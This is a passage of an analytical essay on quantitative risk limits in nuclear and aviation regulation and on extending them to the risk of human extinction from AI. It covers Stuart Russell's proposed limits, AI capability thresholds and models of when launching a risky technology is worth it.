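An engineer designing a pump can't easily tell how it affects a neighbour's chance of cancer, so the NRC's staff needed targets for the reactor itself. The best known is that severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. An industry group had defended this figure in 1981, arguing that the reactors it expected to exist would then have an accident like Three Mile Island only once in several decades. The advisory committee doubted that anybody could prove a much lower frequency, given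 sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It asked instead for a second barrier that would keep the chance of a large release of radioactive material below 1 in 10 if the core did melt.

The target for releases was harder to set. The 1986 policy proposed a frequency below 1 in a million per reactor-year for a "large release", but didn't define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it, then reported in 1993 that any definition would make this target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. The NRC let them stop. They later worked backwards from the goal for sudden deaths and arrived at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. This matches the goal if such a release has a 1 in 20 chance of killing an average person within a mile, since 10^-5 × 1/20 = 5 × 10^-7.

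Other countries chose differently. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists these targets, per reactor-year:

| Country | Core damage | Large release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Canada | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| France | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Russia | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Definitions of a large release vary, so the figures in the last column aren't perfectly comparable. But France and the United States both rely heavily on pressurized-water reactors, so the hundredfold gap between their figures is probably due more to policy than to engineering.

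The American goals have some large gaps. The NRC left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. It also set no goal for limiting land contamination. Its staff conceded that Chernobyl had shown how much this mattered, and the NRC reconsidered after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it still added no goal. The numerical health goals also don't depend on how many people live near the plant. A reactor beside a city and one beside a village could both meet them, although the same accident would kill far more people near the city.

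### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

American nuclear regulation also has a principle similar to ALARP, called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). It requires plants to keep the radiation doses that workers and the public receive as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can. The reasoning depends on a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the smallest doses.

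In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) quotes the order's complaint about "a myopic policy of minimizing even trivial risks". The order also pointed out that other ways of generating electricity have dangers, such as air pollution, which is a fair criticism of any regulator that counts only the risks of what it permits.

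The proposal the NRC published in July 2026 would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which a plant must take stronger precautions as doses approach the limit. But the NRC kept the model. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency decided the evidence doesn't support naming a dose below which radiation is safe. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that the dose limits would stay the same and that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. When she wrote, in late July, the NRC expected to finalize the rule within months.

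The two main criticisms are that the change goes too far and that it does too little. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, told Reuters the change would expose people to more radiation just to save the industry money. Reason argues that the NRC has merely deleted a word, and cites the agency's own estimate that the industry would save only $9.53 million a year. The NRC's chairman expects few changes at existing reactors, which supports Reason's view for now. Lyman's worry is about the longer run, because a company building a new plant would have less reason to take a cheap precaution if its doses were already well below the legal limit.

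These changes concern everyday radiation. The accident goals are a separate policy, which had not changed between 1986 and mid-2025. Later rules have altered the procedure around it. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an October 2026 rule lets companies reuse data from government demonstration reactors, and that the NRC told commenters the rule doesn't alter any underlying safety requirement. A rule published in November would narrow the work of the advisory committee that first drafted the goals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

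### One in a billion per flight hour

In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is a failure, or combination of failures, that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Regulators require each one to have a probability of no more than 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already using this figure in 1988. The FAA updated its rules in 2024 to bring them closer to Europe's.

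The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the derivation in its guidance on certifying large aeroplanes. When regulators devised the target, the historical record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of those accidents were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave all system failures together a limit of

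10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour

Nobody could check this total until every system on the aircraft had been analysed, which is inconvenient for an engineer who is designing only the brakes. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them:

10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

EASA calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, system failures would cause one accident every million hours, the same rate as for all causes in the original record.

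Like Ord's risk budget, this approach divides a fixed total in advance, but among failures rather than centuries. Each designer could work without knowing how much of the total the others had used. A guardian that wanted to cap total risk would similarly have to guess how many dangerous projects people would propose.

The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists its limits. A minor failure, which slightly increases the crew's workload, may happen up to once in 1,000 hours. The limit is once in 100,000 hours for a major failure and once in 10 million hours for a hazardous one, which might seriously injure or kill a few people.

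Suppose airlines buy 1,000 aircraft of one model and fly each for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 9% chance of ever happening. This fits the official wording that such failures should be "extremely improbable", or not expected during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. But if all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents.

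Besides limiting the probability of a catastrophe, American and European aviation regulators require that no single failure can cause one, however unlikely an engineer calculates that failure to be. The nuclear equivalent is "defence in depth", which puts several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. Both rules give some protection when the calculations are wrong.

### Accidents that kill many people

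A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish a thousand scattered deaths from the loss of a whole town. Regulators use F-N curves to make that distinction. The curves grew out of a 1967 proposal by Frank Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. An F-N curve uses deaths instead of iodine. It plots F, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N, on logarithmic scales. A regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and an installation fails the test if its own curve rises above the line.

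The slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be. With a slope of −1,

F = k/N

so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people may then cause as many deaths per year, on average, as accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000. With a slope of −2,

F = k/N²

and an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Each larger band of accidents may cause only a tenth as many deaths per year as the one before.

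HSE's 2001 criterion is a single point. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts often extend this point into a line with a slope of −1. Dutch authorities have used a guide value for hazardous sites with a slope of −2. The two give these maximum frequencies per year:

| Deaths, at least | British criterion, extended | Dutch guide value |
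|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Part of the difference comes from how the regulators use the lines. Risk above the British line is unacceptable, and even below it the owner has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed something in between. They wanted to count N immediate deaths in one accident as N^1.2 deaths, so 100 would count as 251 and 1,000 as almost 4,000. The reactor manufacturer General Atomic suggested two limit lines at about the same time. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one line allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1.

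One reason to count a death for more when other people die in the same accident is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves. It can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that would have recovered from the same losses spread over many years. Another reason is public reaction, which *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* mentions as something society may want regulators to consider. In 1986, the NRC similarly worried that a severe accident would erode confidence in nuclear power even if it did little harm to health. A steep slope also leaves some room for error for very large accidents, where estimates are least reliable because regulators have seen so few.

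The objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that more people may die overall. Under the advisers' formula, a regulator should prefer preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people to preventing 3,900 accidents that kill one person each. The relatives of the 3,900 could reasonably ask for a justification. If the concern is strain on hospitals or errors in the estimates, the regulator could account for those directly. But when an accident destroys something the survivors can't rebuild, the number of deaths leaves out part of the loss, and extinction is the extreme case.

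### What the systems have in common

Britain and the United States both require plants to meet a minimum level of safety, whatever it costs the owner. In Britain the minimum is the 1 in 10,000 limit. For American reactors it is the old standard of adequate protection, while the 1986 goals help the NRC decide how much further to go. Beyond the minimum, regulators also consider costs and benefits. The NRC can order improvements to an existing plant only if they increase safety substantially and are worth their cost. Aviation works in a similar way, though less obviously. A manufacturer can't exceed a failure rate of 10^-9 to make tickets cheaper, but the FAA weighs costs against benefits when it decides whether to write a new rule.

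A guardian that combined a risk budget with a cost-benefit test would be following the same pattern.

Regulators are less consistent about having separate rules for accidents that kill many people. HSE has its 50-death criterion, but the NRC never adopted the extra weighting its advisers proposed for such accidents. The 10^-9 target is the same for a business jet as for a 400-seat airliner, as long as both fall under the rules for large aeroplanes. The FAA does limit the total risk to the public from a commercial rocket launch. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives that limit as 1 in 10,000 per launch, with a limit of 1 in a million for the person in most danger.

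All of these regulators also had a record of past deaths to start from, and they have kept it up to date. Airlines worldwide fly tens of millions of hours a year, so if system failures caused accidents much more often than once in 10 million hours, regulators would soon notice. Nuclear regulators have fewer accidents to learn from. Five reactors suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a rate of about one in 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American target. The comparison is rough, because five is a small number and most of those reactors were never subject to that target, but it does rule out a rate as low as one in a million.

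Calculations alone would be a poorer guide. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. The first calculations put the chance of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times the chance at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as high.

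## Applying regulators' numbers to human extinction

Nuclear and aviation regulators wrote their limits for accidents that kill, at worst, thousands of people, but a guardian would need a limit for one that kills everybody. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed one by extending the nuclear figures.

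### Russell's figure

Russell set out the argument in Whitworth's late 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

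Russell has used other versions. In testimony of December 2, 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI, he said that people would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's meltdown figure as 1 in a million and his extinction figure as the same 1 in 100 million. The meltdown figure differs by a factor of ten between versions while the extinction figure stays the same, which suggests that Russell isn't really deriving one from the other.

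Neither starting point is right for a meltdown. The French and Russian target is 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in 10 million for a large release of radioactive material. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives Finland's target for a large release as about 1 in 2 million. If Russell had started from the French core-damage target and made it stricter by the factor of 10 to 100 he uses in the interview, he would have arrived at a limit of 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million.

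The step from meltdown to extinction matters more than the starting point. Estimates of the deaths that Chernobyl will eventually cause run from a few thousand to tens of thousands. If a large release kills 10,000 people, extinction kills 800,000 times as many. A limit that fell in proportion to the deaths would be

10^-7 / 800,000 = 1.25 × 10^-13

or about 1 in 8 trillion per year. Russell's range is 8,000 to 80,000 times looser than that, so by the standard he appeals to, he is being generous to the AI companies.

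His comparison with natural hazards is more persuasive. He told the court that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk "from asteroids and so on". An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which fits his number. But Ord estimates all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. A limit that kept the risk from AI no higher than the total natural risk could therefore be 100 times looser.

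The NRC's rule for reactors gives one way to derive Russell's stricter figure. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face, and 0.1% of one in a million is one in a billion. But the NRC counts all other accidents as background, including man-made ones. A guardian that did the same with Ord's total of about 1 in 550 per year would get a limit of 1 in 550,000, which permits nearly 2,000 times as much risk. The danger from one technology would also justify accepting more danger from the next.

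Russell's claims about how far AI exceeds the limit seem to measure risk over different periods. If AI is 100,000 times above a limit of 1 in 100 million per year, its risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 10% per century. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). With the same limit, that implies a risk of 10% to 50%. These look like total probabilities of a catastrophe from AI, compared with a limit for a single year. That comparison works if all the danger comes from one launch. If the danger is spread over a century, the smaller multiple is more accurate.

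The estimates of AI risk are also weak evidence. Whitworth lists 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20% from Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, and Russell admitted in his testimony that he couldn't say where such figures come from. But even if they were 1,000 times too high, the risk from AI would be well above Russell's limit.

In January 2026 Russell seemed to go further. Handelsblatt (2026) quotes him as saying that regulation is effective only if compliance reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which for human extinction would presumably be "zero". The interviewer objected that people don't demand zero risk from weapons that can destroy whole nations. Russell conceded the point about weapons, but said that people often exaggerate the risk of extinction from other sources, and that governments at least make enormous efforts to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands. A guardian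 that took zero literally would have to forbid almost everything. Since Russell gives numbers above zero elsewhere, he presumably meant a risk too small to worry about.

### Scaling the limits to eight billion people

Russell's argument uses one target and an unexplained multiplier. The regulators' own rules can supply the multiplier, but they give wildly different answers.

The simplest method uses the limit on risk to an individual. HSE considers an annual risk of death below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues find that many regulators use the same level. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. This method therefore limits extinction risk to 1 in a million per year, however many people there are.

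HSE's criterion for large accidents allows one that kills 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency F falls in proportion to the number of deaths N, then F × N always equals 50/5,000, or 0.01, and for 8 billion people

F = 0.01 / (8 × 10^9) = 1.25 × 10^-12

The Dutch guide value falls with the square of the number of deaths. It is 10^-3/N², which gives the 1 in 100,000 per year that Dutch authorities allow for ten deaths. For everybody on Earth it gives

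F = 10^-3 / (8 × 10^9)² ≈ 1.6 × 10^-23

Aviation's limit of 10^-9 is per flight hour, so it must be converted to a yearly rate. One way is to treat the whole world as a single aircraft that never lands, which is much the same image Russell uses for a future with machines more powerful than people. A year has 8,766 hours, so the limit becomes about 8.8 × 10^-6 per year. But regulators apply 10^-9 to each way that an aircraft can fail catastrophically, and they assume there are 100 of these. The limit for all of them together would be 100 times looser, or 1 in 1,140 per year.

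Human extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as the crash of an aircraft with about 100 on board. If the limit was meant for aircraft of that size, keeping the expected number of deaths constant lowers the limit for one type of failure from 8.8 × 10^-6 to 1.1 × 10^-13.

| Rule | Method of scaling | Highest annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, all failures together | World as one aircraft | 1 in 1,140 |
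| Aviation, one type of failure | World as one aircraft | 1 in 114,000 |
| Individual risk | None needed | 1 in 1 million |
| British 50-death criterion | In proportion to deaths | 1 in 800 billion |
| Aviation, one type of failure | In proportion to deaths | 1 in 9 trillion |
| Dutch guide value | Square of deaths | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 10^19. At the Dutch limit, the average wait for an event would be several trillion times the age of the universe.

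Almost all of this spread comes from a question about values, which is how much worse a disaster becomes as it kills more people. None of it comes from uncertainty about machines or asteroids. The individual limit ignores the number of people, the proportional rules count every death equally, and the Dutch rule gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents. When we extend the Dutch rule from a chemical plant fire to human extinction, that extra weight dominates the result.

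Regulators disagree about the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits range from 1 in a million per year, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. To apply these limits to human extinction, a guardian would have to extrapolate to a death toll 8 million times larger. If the acceptable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the British limit becomes 1 in 8 trillion per year and the Swiss limit becomes 1 in 800 quadrillion per year.

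At $10 million per life, the previous cost-benefit calculation priced a one-in-a-million risk at $80 billion. At the scaled British limit, the expected loss to all of humanity is only about $100,000 a year, yet the guardian would have to refuse a technology that slightly exceeded this limit even if it was worth billions. At the Dutch limit, the expected loss is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Anybody who accepts the Dutch limit must either give enormous weight to future generations or believe that a death counts for vastly more when everyone else dies too. Both positions are respectable, but a guardian that relies on either should say so, because the Dutch authorities weren't considering them when they planned housing around gas depots.

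HSE's criterion also applies to each site separately, so a guardian that used it would still need a cap on the total risk from everything it approved.

The calculations still narrow the range a little. The individual limit is a reasonable upper bound for added risk, because anyone who thinks killing everybody is worse than killing one person should want a limit at least as strict for extinction. On this argument, the added risk could be at most 1 in 10,000 per year, HSE's limit of tolerability for a member of the public, and only if the guardian kept reducing the risk. Ord's estimate of total existential risk is about 18 times that limit.

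### Numbers for global catastrophes

On a few occasions scientists have had to consider a small chance of destroying the world, or at least of doing it great harm.

The best-known number comes from the American atomic bomb programme. In 1942 its physicists worried that the explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. Arthur Compton, one of the programme's leaders, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead in July 1945.

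Probably no one applied this limit at the time. In his 1956 memoir, Compton remembers insisting on a firm conclusion that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea, a standard that would rule out even a three-in-a-million chance. Hans Bethe, who worked on the early calculations, later denied that there was ever such a probability and said the reaction was impossible. In a technical report completed in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that a fusion reaction in air would lose more energy than it produced, but they gave no probability.

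Wherever the three-in-a-million limit on the risk of extinction came from, it allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the about 2.3 billion people then alive. The Second World War killed that many people every six hours on average. Someone who counted only people then alive, and who believed the bomb would shorten the war by even a day, could have accepted a higher risk. Under Russell's looser limit, though, a three-in-a-million risk from this single test would have used up 300 years' allowance.

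Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, compared such limits with ordinary safety policy in his 2004 paper *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without disaster. One group calculated from this record that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

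Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, this bound still allowed 120 expected deaths. A second group's bound allowed 60,000. Few people would approve a physics experiment if they expected it to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argued that to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the annual risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10^-15, or about six expected deaths in a million years, even if future generations were given no weight. He thought one could reasonably demand a limit many orders of magnitude lower if one gave weight to future generations and was somewhat averse to risk.

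The bounds were upper limits based on the cosmic-ray record alone, so he wasn't claiming that the collider was likely to kill 120 people. The second group relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking the scenario impossible. He objected that people had treated the bounds as reassuring in themselves. He wanted scientists and others to agree on an acceptable risk well before any experiment whose safety is in doubt, with help from experts who had no stake in it. That is good advice for a guardian too, because people who have already built a machine tend to find its risk acceptable.

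Space agencies have come closer to Kent's procedure in planning to bring back rocks from Mars, which might, though improbably, contain living organisms. In 2012, before anyone had a sample to release, the European Science Foundation advised that a mission should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing an unsterilized Martian particle as small as 10 nanometres across.

This limit applies only to a leak. For a leak to cause disaster, the sample would also have to contain life that was dangerous and could survive on Earth. If the chance of that was itself one in a million, the chance of disaster would be one in a trillion. The European approach is more practical because engineers can test seals and containers, while nobody can test how Martian microbes would affect the biosphere.

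### Limits for AI

AI companies also set most of their limits on what a model can do, rather than on the harm itself. When a model reaches one of these capability thresholds, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. An example would be the ability to give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving these thresholds from explicit limits on risk. A company would set a maximum acceptable probability for a given amount of harm, work out how a model could cause that harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose it will let a model add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic. Its analysts believe ten groups a year would try to cause one, and that a model with a certain level of skill would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk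 is then about 1 in 1,000 per year, so the company shouldn't release a model with that skill unless its safeguards would defeat at least 99% of the attempts.

Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use the risk limits as one consideration in setting them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They see an advantage in choosing the limit before anyone estimates the risk, since a company could otherwise persuade itself that whatever risk it had found was acceptable. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, so they suggest asking several outside assessors to estimate separate steps towards the harm.

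They also explain that a limit for one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit for all accidents together, which makes it harder to copy a number from another industry. American rocket regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total. For AI, somebody would have to decide whether a limit on extinction risk covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If each of 100 companies is allowed to create a risk of 1 in 100 million per year, the industry is allowed to create a risk of 1 in a million per year.

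Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators have adopted their limits from other industries or countries. They suspect that this won't work for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry, and that regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits directly. Shipping regulators took an intermediate approach, adopting aviation's ratio of risk to benefit and using company revenue to measure benefit. For AI, revenue could miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

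Two years later, companies had made little progress towards risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) found that companies still mostly rely on capability thresholds, which show that harm is possible but often don't account for how likely it is. Companies often leave out the safety margins that European guidance requires, and few add up the separate risks from a model to judge whether the total is acceptable.

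Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers measure how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. This is a problem for anyone keeping a risk budget, because if every model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass while the total risk keeps rising. A guardian that used the rule from Thorstad's model to approve technologies one at a time would have the same problem.

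No major developer is known to have published a maximum acceptable probability of human extinction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It ties this definition to capability thresholds but sets no limit on how often such harm may occur.

The main laws don't set such a limit either. The European Union's AI Act requires the remaining risk of certain high-risk systems to be "acceptable" without giving a number. Its threshold of 10^25 calculations during training only identifies general-purpose models that need closer attention. Ziosi and colleagues note that a voluntary code for complying with the Act lets companies express risk as a probability, a score or just a word such as "moderate". California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe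 as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. By coincidence, HSE's criterion also uses 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency, while California's definition only requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

Russell wants governments to fill this gap. In February 2026 he asked them to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that by September he was calling for a "barrier across the track", which would stop companies from releasing a system until they had shown that it had the necessary safety properties. He compares this with the approval of aeroplanes and medicines.

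He admits that safety is harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane, which only has to stay in the air until the pilot chooses to land. He told Handelsblatt that he therefore favours rules that forbid an AI to copy itself without permission, pass itself off as a human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Such rules are easier to enforce than a limit of 1 in 100 million, though a system could obey all three and still be dangerous.

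### Whether the comparison is fair

An obvious objection to borrowing regulators' numbers is that regulators deal with events that recur. If aircraft systems fail too often, investigators find the cause, manufacturers fix it, and the regulator can tighten the rule. After human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the rule. Aviation's 10^-9 has authority partly because of decades of safe flights, so a guardian can't claim the same authority for its own number.

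Defenders of strict limits can accept this and conclude that people should be more cautious beforehand, because they can't learn from the accident. Nuclear regulators also adopted some limits that experience can't confirm, such as 1 in 10 million for a large release, but they can still use them to reject designs that obviously miss them. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns about rules that would have AI companies produce "fake low probabilities", and values abundant caution above perfectly calibrated estimates. That seems right for a company with a product to sell, but it leaves a guardian with an awkward choice, because abundant caution without a numerical limit could stop almost anything. Some of the difficulty depends on how well anyone can measure such small risks.

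Regulators can also be strict because refusal usually does little harm. When the NRC rejects a reactor, people get their electricity from gas, coal or wind. When the FAA grounds an aircraft, passengers take another one. But if a guardian refuses the only route to a cure for ageing, people may have no alternative, and Bostrom's calculation suggests that those now alive could each lose more than a thousand years of life.

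In the Handelsblatt interview, Russell replies that many of the promised benefits don't require artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that at least match people at everything. His example is the specialized AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, work that earned a Nobel Prize in 2024. Where such a tool can do the job, he is right, and the guardian can refuse the more dangerous system with little loss. But one success in biology doesn't show that narrow tools could do everything a general system could. A guardian would have to ask in each case what people would lose by using the safer substitute or waiting for it.

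A fixed limit fails most clearly when the risky technology also reduces other risks. Suppose that a new vaccine platform adds a 1 in 10 million annual chance of extinction but lowers the annual chance from natural and engineered pandemics by 1 in 100,000. The platform exceeds Russell's limit at least tenfold, yet it removes about 100 times as much risk as it adds. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle that safety engineers already use for such cases, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A guardian that borrowed a regulator's number would likewise need to apply it to the net change in risk.

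## Whether waiting makes humanity safer

A vaccine platform that would lower existential risk by 1 in 100,000 a year does nothing until people use it. If the guardian spends twenty years checking it first, the extra risk to humanity adds up to 1 in 5,000. The checks are worth it only if they remove more risk than that.

People who agree about how bad extinction is can still disagree about how fast a guardian should let technology advance, because they disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. In Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument, a year of delay reduces the expected value of the future by about a billionth. But if the world has a background risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the delayed technology would have ended it, then a year of delay reduces that value by about a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

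### Binder's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* credits Binder with a minimal 2021 model of this trade-off. In the model, humanity faces a background risk of h per year. It can launch a superintelligence at any time, with a one-off risk q of killing everyone. Safety research lowers q by a fraction s each year that humanity waits. If the launch succeeds, all existential risk ends permanently.

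The chance of surviving t years of waiting is e^(−ht). If q(t) is the launch risk after that wait, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

P = e^(−ht) × (1 − q(t))

Suppose the guardian waits slightly longer. It loses chances of success at the rate h × (1 − q), because a catastrophe may come before the launch. It gains them at the rate s × q, because the launch gets safer. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

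s × q > h × (1 − q)

The two sides are equal, and P is at its highest, when

q = h/(h + s)

If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 1 in 1,000, the guardian should launch when the risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the background risk is only 1 in 100,000, it should hold out for about 0.01%. (For a fall of exactly 10% over a year, the continuous rate s is 0.105, which changes the first answer from 0.99% to 0.94%.)

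If the launch risk starts at 10%, the guardian waits 23 years in the more dangerous world, which gives humanity a 96.7% chance of survival. In the safer world, it waits 69 years and the chance is 99.9%. If the guardian launches at once, the chance is 90%.

The rule for people now alive, which let a guardian launch at a risk of 18.6%, has almost the same form, but it replaces the background risk to humanity with each person's ordinary chance of dying, about 1 in 40 a year. Similarly, a government that feared destruction in a nuclear war might put its own annual risk at 1%. With s at 10%, it would launch at a risk of up to 9%, even if the risk to humanity justified accepting only 1%. Publishing a safety technique could therefore raise existential risk. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, a government that would otherwise have waited would launch.

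In the model, the guardian's only goal is humanity's survival. The model treats all successful launches as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. It also assumes that the guardian can build the system whenever it tries, but this matters less than it seems, because a failed attempt that does no harm leaves the guardian with the same choice. If the background risk h never falls, extinction is certain in the end without a launch, so the guardian should eventually launch however dangerous the system is. Even a 50% chance of extinction would be worth taking if research could never lower it.

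Most technologies would remove only part of the background risk, and the same calculation works for them if h stands for the part they remove. The vaccine platform removes 1 in 100,000 a year, so with s at 10% its cut-off is about 0.01%, however large the other risks are. For a technology that removes no existential risk, such as a new kind of entertainment, h and the cut-off are both zero. If it is even slightly risky, any case for allowing it has to rest on its other benefits rather than on the dangers of waiting.

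### Why faster growth could be safer

Binder's model fixes the background risk in advance, but economic growth could change it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) argued that humanity may be in Sagan's time of perils because it isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument in a new version of the paper.

They first assume that the annual risk depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative risk is then the sum, over all levels, of the annual risk times the years spent at that level. Suppose humanity spends a century at a level with an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, then a century at 3 in 1,000, and is safe afterwards. The annual risks add up to 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level, and the chance falls to 18%. The annual risk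 would then triple after fifty years instead of a hundred, and people alive at the time might well blame the faster progress, even though it had made humanity's long-run survival more likely.

This depends on the risk eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect safety is that richer people will pay more for it, as they do in Jones's model. In the second part of their model, A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest to reduce risk, for instance by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk is

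D × A^α × x^β

where D is a constant, α and β are positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology always raises the risk if people keep consuming the same share of what they could.

With α = 1, β = 2 and Jones's curvature of γ = 2, technology that became eight times as productive would raise the risk eightfold if x stayed the same. But once people are rich, the best policy in this model is to cut x to a quarter. People still consume twice as much as before, and the risk is 8 × (1/4)², or half its old level. Technology that improves 2% a year takes about a century to become eight times as productive. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century, the total chance of catastrophe is about 14%. At 4% growth, it is about 7%.

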